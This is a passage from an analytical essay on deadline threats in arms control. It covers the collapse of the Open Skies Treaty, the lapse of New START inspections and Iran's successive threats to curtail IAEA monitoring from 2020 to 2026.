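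The announcement was framed as a deadline threat, but the American government behaved as if it had already decided to leave. In February Russia had allowed a flight to cover 505 km over Kaliningrad, yet the United States still gave notice in May. That timing ensured the withdrawal would take effect before a new president could take office. As *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* points out, the administration ignored preconditions for withdrawal that Congress had written into law the year before. In July the Air Force cancelled its plans to buy new observation aircraft. President Trump said there was "a very good chance" of a new agreement, but none followed, and the United States left on 22 November.

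Full compliance would have required Russia to reopen the strip along the border on American terms, and so to treat Abkhazia and South Ossetia as part of Georgia, contradicting its position since 2008. In 2018 Russia had offered to open the strip if Georgia lifted its 2012 ban on Russian flights. That offer might have been the basis for a deal, but a deal would also have needed Georgia's consent.

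Russia and the United States could no longer fly over each other, but America's allies could still fly over Russia, and Russia suspected that they would share the pictures with the United States. On 12 November the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, demanded written legal guarantees that the remaining members would not give the United States data on Russia or bar Russian flights over American bases in Europe. Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that on 11 December Russia submitted a draft decision to the treaty's consultative commission, which was going to discuss it on 25 January. Then, on 22 December, Russia sent the other members a diplomatic note saying that it would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the draft in legally binding form before 1 January.

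European members of the Open Skies Treaty had ten days, over Christmas, to answer Russia's demand. On 29 December, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov promised a "harsh response" if they gave in to the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*. Sixteen of them refused the demand the next day but offered to keep discussing it in the treaty's commission.

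Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it was starting the domestic procedures for withdrawal, which the head of its delegation in Vienna expected to be complete by the summer. It now addressed its threat to Washington, and officials said they might adjust their decision if the United States clearly signalled that it would return. Joe Biden had condemned the American exit as a candidate, but as president he could rejoin only with the approval of two thirds of the Senate or by a controversial legal shortcut. His State Department told allies at the end of March that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message".

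Russia had said that it would accept no special procedure to make the American return easier, and the lower house of its parliament voted unanimously for withdrawal on 19 May, eight days before Biden's government officially declined to return. Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, Russia gave notice on 18 June, and it left six months later.

### What the flights were worth

Pompeo declared on the day the United States left the treaty that "America is more secure because of it", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020). The United States had less to lose than most members because military and commercial satellites often take pictures at least as good as those from the treaty's aircraft. But satellites keep to fixed orbits and cannot see through cloud with ordinary cameras, and most members had few or none of their own. The flights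 gave small and medium-sized European countries an independent source of information.

These countries lost a great deal when Russia left. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, including more than half of Canada's. NATO members did not fly over one another, so they had few places left they wanted to observe. Graef notes that some countries might find the missions too expensive to continue. Sweden had also decided to stop leasing out its aircraft in 2022, which made it harder for members without their own to fly missions.

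Russia and the West disagreed about who gained from the American exit. A group of retired European commanders and defence ministers warned in May 2020 that Russia would still be able to watch American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, attributes Russia's own exit partly to politics and partly to fear of the opposite imbalance, in which the Americans would still see the data through their allies. Both concerns were valid, and who gained depended on whether the allies shared their photographs.

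In 2011, Russia had cited the Open Skies flights as one reason not to regret losing the CFE data. According to the Arms Control Association, the Vienna Document was the only part of Europe's conventional arms control system that survived after 2023. Under it, OSCE members exchange data and accept some inspections.

### Nuclear treaties, with and without a date

In December 2018, the United States gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance with the 1987 Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It accused Russia of breaching the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the deadline put only the ban on the missiles at risk.

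Russia set no deadline when it stopped inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The two governments had jointly paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia halted them on its own, complaining of obstacles to its inspections in the United States, and none has taken place since. In February 2023 Putin suspended the data exchanges as well. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. He later said Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits.

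Without inspectors, the United States could still rule out a large breach but not a small one. In January 2025 the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspectors had been able to check how many warheads a particular missile carried, which satellite photographs do not show. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that the inspections had helped American intelligence understand Russia's forces and had helped the Russians understand American ones.

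In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Héloïse Fayet, a French analyst quoted in Daily Sabah's *Nuclear treaty’s expiry signals shift for world powers*, pointed out that the offer left out inspections, which she considered the most important part of the treaty. Trump liked the idea but did not follow it up, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a press report from that day saying that negotiators had discussed keeping to the limits informally, though neither president had agreed and the report did not mention verification.

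No successor was ready when New START expired, so for the first time since 1972 no treaty limited American and Russian strategic weapons. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. The satellites that were supposed to make up for the missing inspectors also lost some protection, because New START had forbidden each side to interfere with those the other used to verify compliance.

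### Why the dates moved nobody

Doubt about the threats explains little of why the other parties refused to concede. Most European officials expected Russia to suspend the CFE treaty, and nobody had much reason to think the Trump administration was bluffing about Open Skies. A party that believes a threat will still refuse if conceding would be worse for it than having the threat carried out.

One possible explanation is that the threatener preferred to leave. The evidence for this is strongest in the American exit from Open Skies. The US government chose a timetable its successor could not undo, and it stopped planning for new aircraft while it was supposedly waiting for Russia. In the earlier notation, *b* was larger than *c*, meaning that getting out was worth more to it than the treaty. Russia's preference is less clear. In 2007 it passed up the best offer it had received since 1999,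 and by 2010 its officials were saying that the original CFE Treaty no longer served its security. But it had ratified the adapted treaty, and it went on attending meetings and discussing the package. It probably wanted to be rid of the old limits in any case and hoped to get a better treaty afterwards. If so, NATO could not have saved the inspections by conceding a little more.

Russia's attitude to Open Skies seems to have changed when the United States left. While both were members, each flew over the other's territory. After the American withdrawal, Russia would still have had to admit flights by America's allies but could no longer fly over the United States, which made staying less attractive. A written promise not to pass photographs to Washington could not have reassured Russia much, because it had no way to check for violations. Russia's ultimatum may have been partly a way to blame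 others for its own departure.

It also mattered that the other parties had little to lose. One European official told the Arms Control Association in 2007 that there would be no need to "panic", and the State Department's 2011 judgement suggests that he was right, at least about the first few years. Armies take time to move and are hard to hide, whereas a government can remove highly enriched uranium from a storage hall in an afternoon. In the Open Skies case, Russia had also stopped its own flights in late 2020, and the Europeans who refused the ultimatum were giving up flights that Russia's quarantine rules had already made almost impossible.

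Officials acknowledged that Norway, Turkey and the Baltic states had more reason to worry about a suspension than NATO members further from Russia. But these countries were also near the flanks, where Russia wanted the limits on its forces abolished. The allies with the most to lose from a lapse in monitoring would therefore probably also have lost the most from a concession to prevent it.

The best explanation for the failure of the CFE threat is that Russia demanded too much. NATO would have had to drop its support for Georgia and Moldova, which both wanted Russian troops out, and accept unlimited Russian forces on the flanks. It could not have met the deadline anyway, because dozens of parliaments do not ratify a treaty in five months. Even under the American plan, the treaty would not have entered into force until the summer of 2008. Russia could have asked for a signed agreement in December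 and waited for parliaments to ratify it, but it did not.

The written guarantees that Russia demanded in 2020 seem much easier to grant. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) described them as confirming members' existing commitments under the treaty, which barred them from giving the data to a country outside it. The deadline probably made the guarantees harder to accept. If the sixteen Europeans had signed within ten days, they would have given up any chance to negotiate the text and conceded that Russia could bypass the commission whenever it was impatient. They might have accepted something similar at the meeting on 25 January, and Russia would have lost very little by waiting for it.

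The smaller European governments could also seldom give the threatening country what it wanted. Only Russia could have met the American demand of May 2020, and by early 2021 only the United States could have met Russia's. The countries that relied most on the flights could not stop either from leaving.

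## Iran, 2020 to 2022: a deadline written into law

In the disputes over European treaties, governments set the deadlines and could have changed them. In December 2020, Iran's parliament tried to prevent the president from changing a deadline by writing it into law and making it a crime to obstruct that law.

The law arose from problems with the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran had agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep only about 200 kg of enriched uranium, in return for relief from sanctions. It also accepted much more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily on request, cameras filmed the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and the IAEA tracked uranium ore concentrate until it reached a conversion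 plant. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with that title, puts the cost of this extra work at €9.2 million a year.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year, then began to break them in stages. In January 2020 it renounced all limits on its nuclear operations but said it would cooperate with inspectors as before. When Joe Biden won the presidential election that November, monitoring was one of the few parts of the deal that Iran still honoured.

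### Article 6 and the articles around it

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Iran blamed Israel, and many hardliners demanded retaliation. Parliament fast-tracked a bill on the nuclear programme with 232 of 246 votes, according to Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020).

Only Article 6 of the resulting law contains the deadline threat. It required Iran to end inspections beyond those in the safeguards agreement after two months unless its banking links and oil sales were restored. Article 6 also required the proceeds of those sales to return to Iran at once, according to the translation in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*. Parliament had wanted a one-month deadline, but the Guardian Council, a panel of jurists and scholars that reviews all Iranian legislation, extended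 it to two, according to The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*.

Articles 1 to 5 set no such condition. They ordered the government to start enriching to 20 percent immediately, to begin installing at least 1,000 advanced centrifuges within three months and to open a uranium metal factory within five. The other parties could therefore have met the whole demand in Article 6 and still faced a growing nuclear programme. If they lifted all sanctions, including those over human rights, Article 7 required the government only to report this to parliament, where two committees would assess the report. Iran's diplomats said in a note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), that Iran's steps were reversible under the law if the others kept their commitments and lifted the sanctions, but the law does not order anyone to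 reverse them.

Article 6 also addressed its demand to the wrong governments. It names Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, none of which had imposed the most damaging sanctions. European firms that resumed buying Iranian oil would have risked American penalties. The law's supporters expected it to force Europe to act, an idea most people in Europe treated as ridiculous, according to the Iran Times (2020). Only the United States could meet the demand, and Biden would not take office until 20 January.

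### When the two months were up

Press accounts of the deadline differ from the text of the law and from one another. The Iran Primer's timeline gives one month, the period in the bill before the Guardian Council changed it. The Iran Times counted two months from 12 December to get 12 February. A Reuters report, which The Algemeiner published as *Iran Will Expel UN Nuclear Inspectors Unless Sanctions Are Lifted*, gave 21 February. On 15 February the foreign ministry's spokesman, Saeed Khatibzadeh, also gave 21 February as the deadline, but Iran told the IAEA in a letter the same day that it would stop on the 23rd.

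The law's sixty days run from its enactment, which would put the deadline at the beginning of February. But according to Iran's note to the IAEA, the law appeared in the official gazette on 10 December and entered into force on 25 December. Sixty days after 25 December is 23 February, so the government seems to have counted from the latest date it could. If so, Biden had 34 days in office before the deadline instead of about 13.

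### Whose hands the law tied

Article 8 makes the president and other officials responsible for carrying out the law, and Article 9 makes it a felony to refuse or obstruct it. In the earlier notation, parliament raised *a*, the penalty for backing down, for a president who had not wanted to make the threat. President Hassan Rouhani said on 2 December that the law would harm diplomacy. His foreign minister, Javad Zarif, promised the next day to carry it out, although the government had lobbied against it. The Financial Tribune reported that the cabinet adopted implementing regulations on 20 December.

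The penalties could not bind the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on all matters of state. Khalaji (2020), in *Iran's New Nuclear Law*, called the legislation as much theatre as reality. He recalled that some members of parliament had threatened to block the nuclear deal in 2015, but Khamenei sent word to approve it and parliament did so in less than twenty minutes. Khalaji added that Khamenei often let parliament and the president quarrel in public because it weakened both, and that he seemed reluctant to take irreversible steps that might spoil an offer of talks from Biden. The government also sent mixed messages. Zarif told a conference in Rome that it would have to obey the law, while at home Rouhani told parliament not to rush. A foreign government could reasonably suspect that Iran's government was using parliament as an excuse.

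On 4 January 2021 Iran began enriching to 20 percent, as Article 1 required. This gave skeptics of the law reason to raise *p*, the probability that Iran would also carry out Article 6. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, took the law as given. On 11 February he offered to look for a framework compatible with it, and ten days later he said, "This law is going to be applied."

The law probably bound Rouhani, but Khamenei could still have set it aside in return for a large enough concession. This made the deadline less dangerous than one nobody could move. Outsiders could not tell whether Iran was acting because the law required it or because Khamenei wanted it to.

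### Expulsion, or fewer inspections

On 9 January Ahmad Amirabadi Farahani, a member of parliament, said that Iran would "definitely expel the IAEA inspectors" if the sanctions stayed. Pompeo (2021), still secretary of state, responded the same day in *Iran Threatening to Expel U.N. Investigators*. He claimed that the law required expulsion and that Iran was using its nuclear programme "to extort the international community". According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, Iran's foreign ministry replied that ending inspections beyond the safeguards agreement did not mean expelling the inspectors. The text of the law supports the ministry. A month earlier, Pompeo himself had said, more accurately, that the law would reduce Iran's cooperation with the IAEA.

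A counterpart would infer very different intentions from the two versions of Iran's threat. To expel every inspector, Iran would have had to break its safeguards agreement and leave its enriched uranium unmonitored, as one would expect of a government about to build a bomb. If it ended only the additional measures, inspectors would lose their short-notice visits and their ability to monitor centrifuge production, but they could still check the uranium. Farahani's exaggeration therefore made Iran look more dangerous and did nothing to hasten sanctions relief.

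In February, Iran's intelligence minister said that a country under constant pressure might fight back like a "cornered cat" and seek nuclear weapons. Khatibzadeh rejected this and cited a religious decree by Khamenei against such weapons, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Says It Will End Snap IAEA Inspections*. When Iran did reduce its cooperation, Israel's foreign minister called its policy a "declaration of intent" to go on developing nuclear capabilities in secret. Britain, France and Germany called the step a further violation of the 2015 deal but continued to support talks, according to Crisis Group.

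### What stopped on 23 February

Zarif had said that inspectors would keep their access if "favorable actions" came before the deadline. On 18 February, the United States agreed to attend a meeting with Iran if the European Union issued an invitation, and it withdrew the Trump administration's claim that UN sanctions were back in force. It also joined the three European governments that day in warning Iran not to limit access. Davenport (2021), in *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement*, writes that neither Biden nor the Iranian leadership appeared to want to make the first move. Iran wanted sanctions lifted before it returned to the deal's limits, and the United States wanted the reverse.

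Grossi flew to Tehran and returned on 21 February with a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" that would last up to three months. An unpublished annex contained the details. Iran would end the additional measures, as the law required, and continue to apply its safeguards agreement in full. The additional cameras and meters would go on recording, but Iran would keep the data. The IAEA's reports from February and September 2021 show what changed:

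| Monitoring before 23 February 2021 | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|
| Short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol | Ended |
| Daily access to the enrichment plants on request | Regular access, but no longer daily |
| Continuous monitoring of centrifuge production and storage | Cameras recorded, but the IAEA could not see the footage |
| Iranian reports on heavy water, which the IAEA checked | No reports or checks, though the meter was supposed to keep recording |
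| Inspections under the safeguards agreement | Continued |

RANE, a risk analysis firm, considered the law ambiguous enough to allow this arrangement. Article 6 ended "inspections", and one could argue that a recording no inspector sees is not an inspection. Parliament disagreed. On 22 February it voted 221 to 6 to take up a report calling the understanding a "clear violation" of the law, and it asked the judiciary to hold Rouhani to account. Mojtaba Zonnoor, who had sponsored the original motion, called the arrangement an insult to parliament. Another member tweeted, "The president on the way to court!" Compromising therefore carried a real risk for Rouhani, but the arrangement still ran for its full three months.

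### A second threat, to erase the recordings

The interim arrangement led to a new deadline threat with much the same demand. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand over the recordings if the other side lifted the sanctions within three months, and would otherwise delete them "forever".

The IAEA would lose its view of later activity if Iran stopped filming, and its record of earlier activity if Iran erased the recordings. As the cameras ran, the footage Iran could erase grew from one day's worth on 24 February to three months' worth by late May. The interim arrangement therefore reduced *L*, the counterpart's loss, at first but then allowed it to grow again.

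Iran could carry out this threat only once, and it would then have nothing left to trade. It also needed the recordings if it wanted to restore the 2015 deal, because they were the best evidence that it had declared all its new centrifuges. Grossi said on 23 February that if Iran destroyed everything, there would be "no confidence anymore". Keeping the data did Iran very little harm, so it had good reason to extend its own deadline.

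Iran soon used the arrangement to make a smaller demand. Days after Grossi's visit, the United States proposed that the IAEA's Board of Governors pass a resolution criticising Iran, partly over uranium particles that inspectors had found at old undeclared sites. According to TRT World, Iran said in a paper it circulated that it would regard such a resolution as the end of the arrangement. The Board could meet this demand far more easily than the United States could lift its sanctions.

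The three months ended in late May. On 23 May the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, said that the IAEA no longer had any right to the images and that Khamenei supported this decision. TRT World reported that another member wanted them erased immediately. The next day Grossi and Iran's atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, agreed to store the existing data and keep recording until 24 June. Salehi had said in March that Iran would delete the recordings if there was no deal, but he kept them when none was reached.

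Four days later Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had decided not to erase the data for up to a month, but had not extended the understanding. The distinction gave Iran more freedom, because it could reverse its own decision whenever it liked. Grossi replied in June that the two sides should agree on any decision to continue or end the arrangement.

### Lapse, repair and removal

Iran did not answer Grossi's letter about what would happen after 24 June, and the extension lapsed. The IAEA asked for an immediate response. Iran's ambassador in Vienna said that his government had made a political decision to keep the recordings to help the talks on the 2015 deal, and that the IAEA was not entitled to them. Khatibzadeh said on 28 June that there was no new decision to delete them. The IAEA heard only informally that its equipment was still running.

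This silence damaged the record even though Iran had erased nothing. The IAEA's standard practice is to service equipment that does not transmit to Vienna at least every three months, and that period ended around 24 August without a visit. In early September the IAEA reported that it was significantly less confident that it could maintain continuity of knowledge. The record also had a gap at Karaj, where a workshop made centrifuge parts. Iran removed all four IAEA cameras there after apparent sabotage on 23 June. When it showed them to inspectors in September, one was in pieces and its storage medium was missing.

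On 12 September, Grossi and Salehi's successor, Mohammad Eslami, agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under both sides' seals. Western governments then decided not to seek a resolution criticising Iran at that month's Board meeting. Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment* explains that a resolution could have ended hopes of wider talks with Iran's new president, Ebrahim Raisi. Avoiding the resolution was probably the clearest benefit Iran got from holding the recordings, and it only had to allow maintenance in return.

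Iran carried out most of the agreement. Inspectors serviced the equipment everywhere except Karaj, where Iran turned them away on 26 September. The two sides settled that dispute in December, after the IAEA agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera. Grossi hoped the new cameras would help "put the story back together", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. But no IAEA camera had filmed the workshop for about six months, and the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had made parts there in that time.

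By the spring of 2022 the talks on restoring the deal had been stuck for months, mainly because Iran wanted the United States to take its Revolutionary Guard Corps off a list of terrorist organisations. On 30 May Grossi reported that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the uranium at three undeclared sites, which dated from before 2003. Iranian officials warned that they would respond if the Board acted. The Board passed a resolution on 8 June by 30 votes to 2, with three abstentions. The Arms Control Association called the resolution relatively mild, and necessary because Iran had dragged out the investigation for years.

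Iran then had 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a heavy water meter removed. About 40 cameras covered by its safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The Board had avoided a resolution in September but risked one nine months later, perhaps because the recordings had become less valuable. Iran had promised to release them only if the parties restored the 2015 deal. As that became less likely, the other governments had less reason to make concessions to protect footage they might never see.

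The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) said the recordings might still be enough to check Iran's declarations after an interruption of at most three to four weeks. After a longer interruption, inspectors would need significantly more stringent measures, and no deal was reached within the four weeks.

### A rescue or a reward

Iran carried out part of the threat in Article 6, ending the additional inspections but leaving the cameras running. It did not obtain the banking and oil relief it had demanded. The law deserves little credit for the talks that followed, because Khalaji was already writing about a possible offer from Biden the day after it passed. By February, the other governments had no strong reason to think Iran was bluffing, but meeting its demand would have been too large a concession. The United States would have had to give up its main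 means of pressure within weeks of Biden's inauguration, while Articles 1 to 5 still required Iran to expand its programme.

The arrangement gave both sides more time to negotiate, and Iran also used that time to enrich uranium. Its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent grew from less than 18 kg in February 2021 to 238 kg in May 2022, when it also had 43 kg enriched to 60 percent. The Arms Control Association estimated that Iran could make enough weapon material for a bomb in under ten days, though building the weapon would take another one to two years. Inspectors could still measure this uranium, but they could no longer be fully confident that Iran had declared all the centrifuges it had made since February 2021, some of which it might have put in a hidden plant.

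Grossi called the February arrangement a temporary solution that "salvages" the situation. According to Crisis Group, the US government praised his efforts to maintain the necessary cooperation but expressed concern about the end of the Additional Protocol.

The opposing argument is that such compromises reward pressure. Before the arrangement existed, Pompeo (2020) warned in *Iran's Efforts at Intimidation Must Not Be Rewarded* against answering Iran's "dangerous gamesmanship" with "economic appeasement". The arrangement was not a reward by that standard, because it brought Iran no sanctions relief. But RANE expected it to preserve European goodwill and help Iran avoid new sanctions while its programme advanced. If that was right, the arrangement lowered *c*, what Iran stood to lose by cutting back inspections. It also gave Iran a growing stock of recordings that it could threaten to destroy.

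Still, without the arrangement, the IAEA would probably have lost the additional cameras at once in February 2021. Both governments said they wanted the 2015 deal back, and inspectors would have needed the footage to make it work again, so Grossi was right to accept the arrangement. It became less useful as the talks dragged on, because it preserved information for a settlement that never came. By June 2022 the IAEA had still not seen the data the cameras had collected since February 2021.

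## Iran, 2025 and 2026: two deadlines set against each other

The footage that Iran withheld in 2021 never filled the gap in the monitoring record. In May 2025 the IAEA admitted that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme, according to *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025), a commentary from the British research institute Chatham House. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at the enrichment plants, but an Iranian official had already threatened to end that access too.

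### A warning in April and a war in June

In April 2025, two days before American and Iranian envoys were due to meet in Oman, Khamenei's adviser Ali Shamkhani wrote on X that continuing "external threats" could lead Iran to expel the inspectors. He added that Iran might move its enriched material to undisclosed places, TRT World reported. His warning included a demand and a threatened act but no deadline. He was responding to President Trump, who had repeated the day before that he would use force if Iran did not end its nuclear programme.

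Tammy Bruce, a State Department spokeswoman, said such a threat was "inconsistent with Iran's claims of a peaceful nuclear programme" and that expelling inspectors would be a miscalculation. The earlier Bayes example makes the same inference, that a government threatening to end inspections looks more likely to be hiding something. But Shamkhani's warning also fits an innocent motive, because a government that expects an air raid will hide whatever it values, whether or not it wants a bomb.

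On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations because of its lack of cooperation with the long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. Iran had just told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were going to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and they never went. The Los Angeles Times reported that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

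The sequence of events does not show that Iran was bombed for threatening to expel inspectors. Trump's threats of force came before Shamkhani's warning, and Iran had expelled nobody when the attack began. The Board's finding came only a day before the attack, too late to have prompted the preparation of a twelve-day air campaign. The most the evidence supports is that the warning may have hardened suspicions in Washington, as Bruce's reply suggests.

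The warning did not deter an attack. Israel struck, and the United States joined in, although both could expect to lose the inspectors' reports. The attack then gave Iran more reason to carry out its threat. In the earlier notation, Iran's loss from ending inspections, *c*, had included the risk of provoking an air raid, so it fell once Iran had suffered one anyway. Iran's gain from ending them, *b*, rose because Iran feared that the inspectors' findings would help guide the next strike.

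Before the end of June, parliament passed a law ordering the government to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Of the 223 members present, 221 voted for it, according to Al-Manar's *نواب إيرانيون يطالبون بإدراج مشاريع الانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, which the Lebanese broadcaster took from Iran's Mehr news agency. The suspension would last until others respected Iran's sovereignty, its nuclear sites and scientists were safe, and it could exercise its NPT rights, which in parliament's view include enriching uranium at home.

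Unlike the 2020 law, this one cut off cooperation first and then set conditions for resuming it that nobody could easily meet. The IAEA cannot protect anyone from air strikes, and the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the agency in September that Iran's enrichment capabilities "must be completely dismantled".

### The European clock

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, had a deadline of their own to use. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, contains a procedure called snapback for restoring the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. It works in four steps:

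1. A party to the deal complains to the Council that another party is seriously violating it.
2. The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution.
4. If the Council passes nothing, the old sanctions return.

A veto usually protects the accused state, because one friendly permanent member can stop the Council from punishing it. Under snapback, the veto worked against Iran. The Council did not have to vote for the sanctions, so Russia and China could not block them, and Britain or France could veto any attempt to stop them.

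The E3 triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. From then on, sanctions would return unless someone acted to stop them, which is close to Schelling's example of a driver who throws out the steering wheel. The E3's power to use snapback was also due to expire in October, so Iran had good reason to believe the threat.

Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that the E3 offered to extend the deadline for using snapback if Iran agreed to resume talks with the United States, meet its safeguards obligations and deal with its stock of highly enriched uranium. This would have been a new kind of interim arrangement, in which the inspecting side kept the power to reimpose sanctions for longer and the inspected side restored some access.

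But an extension needed a new Council resolution, which the United States could veto. The E3 had therefore started a countdown that they could not stop without US consent, which made their threat more believable but also weakened the credibility of their offer.

### A promise that would lapse with the sanctions

On 9 September, twelve days into the thirty-day period, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an Egyptian-mediated agreement with Grossi in Cairo on how inspections might resume. Araghchi warned that Iran would consider the agreement terminated after "any hostile act", including the return of UN sanctions (Hairsine, 2025, *Iran, UN nuclear watchdog progress on nuclear inspections*). The E3's deadline for restoring sanctions therefore also set the date for his threat.

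Neither side published the text, and the two signatories described it differently. Grossi said it gave a clear understanding of inspection procedures and was fully in line with the safeguards agreement. Araghchi told Iranian television that what access inspectors would get was still to be discussed and would depend on reports Iran would issue. Chatham House understood that the agreement covered the enriched uranium and every site, including the bombed ones, but it contained no timetable. The E3 considered this insufficient.

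Iran's threat to end the Cairo agreement was a threat to withdraw a promise, because the inspectors had not yet returned to the bombed sites. In the earlier example, the counterpart lost 5 if monitoring lapsed and 3 if it conceded. If the E3 thought Cairo had a one-in-five chance of bringing the inspectors back, their expected loss from the agreement ending would be only 1, less than the 3 they would lose by conceding. They would refuse to concede even if they were certain that Araghchi meant what he said.

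On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it. The next day Iran threatened to suspend cooperation with the IAEA if the sanctions returned, although Iranian law already required that suspension.

Iranian officials had also repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT if the sanctions came back. Chatham House wrote that European negotiators did not seem to find this credible and that it was not clear how leaving would benefit Iran. That is an outsider's impression, but the negotiators had good reason to doubt the threat. Leaving takes three months and would not have lifted any sanctions. Israel and the United States, which had bombed Iran three months earlier, might also have taken a notice of withdrawal as a decision to build a weapon.

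On 26 September, two days before the deadline, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told reporters that Iran would not leave the NPT over the sanctions. A bluffing government would normally keep quiet at least until the deadline. He may have decided that the threat could no longer win anything after the Council's vote, and that reassuring anyone considering another attack was more urgent.

The two sides disagree about why they found no compromise in the last days. The E3 said that Iran "did not engage seriously" with their offer. Araghchi said that he and France had made progress on a framework for an extension, but that France could not get American approval. Pezeshkian said that Washington had rejected understandings between Iran and the Europeans, and that American officials had failed to turn up for a meeting. Both accounts could be partly true, since Iran could have offered enough to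 satisfy the E3 and still have refused the direct talks that the United States demanded.

The sanctions returned on 28 September. So did the Council's old prohibition on enriching uranium.

### An agreement ended twice

Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, and in October it declared the agreement void. The IAEA reported on 12 November that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. But Iran had not formally notified the IAEA, so it could end the agreement again.

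In a resolution on 20 November, the Board told Iran to comply with its safeguards agreement "fully and without qualification" and to account for its enriched uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the vote was 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said the resolution would have consequences, and Araghchi then told the agency that the Cairo agreement was terminated.

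Iran carried out this threat but achieved very little by doing so. The threat had not stopped the sanctions in September or the Board in November. Iran may have gained some credit at home for keeping its word. Abroad, the episode was weak evidence that Iran would carry out a threat when it had more to lose, since it lost almost nothing by cancelling an agreement it had never implemented.

The E3 did no better with their own threat. They had wanted inspections, information about the uranium, and talks between Iran and the United States, but they got none of these by the deadline, and they had used up a power that they could use only once. Chatham House had warned a week before the deadline that Iran might have no reason to work with the IAEA once the sanctions were back. But the E3 would have lost the power within weeks anyway, and the Cairo agreement was too little to trade it for. A date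 for a first visit to Isfahan, or a report on the uranium, might have been worth a short extension.

### The second war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Their strikes hit nuclear facilities, including Natanz. Nothing in the published record shows that Iran's threats over inspections caused this attack either.

Inspectors seemed close to returning that summer. On 10 June the Board demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The following week Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi said on 24 June that inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the details.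 As in Cairo, the details were not settled, and the inspectors did not return to the bombed sites. On 1 September the IAEA reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency".

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, as they had in November, but four more members voted in favour and four fewer abstained. (The Times of Israel traces the referral to the non-compliance finding of June 2025, whereas Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates that finding to June 2026 and attributes it to the refusal of access.)

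In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action. The Council's main penalty, sanctions, was also already in force. When the Board referred Iran in 2006, the country stood to lose its trade and its good standing. In 2026 it was under a naval blockade, and the United States had destroyed five of its oil tankers in the week of the vote.

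### Whether war or bargaining closed the sites

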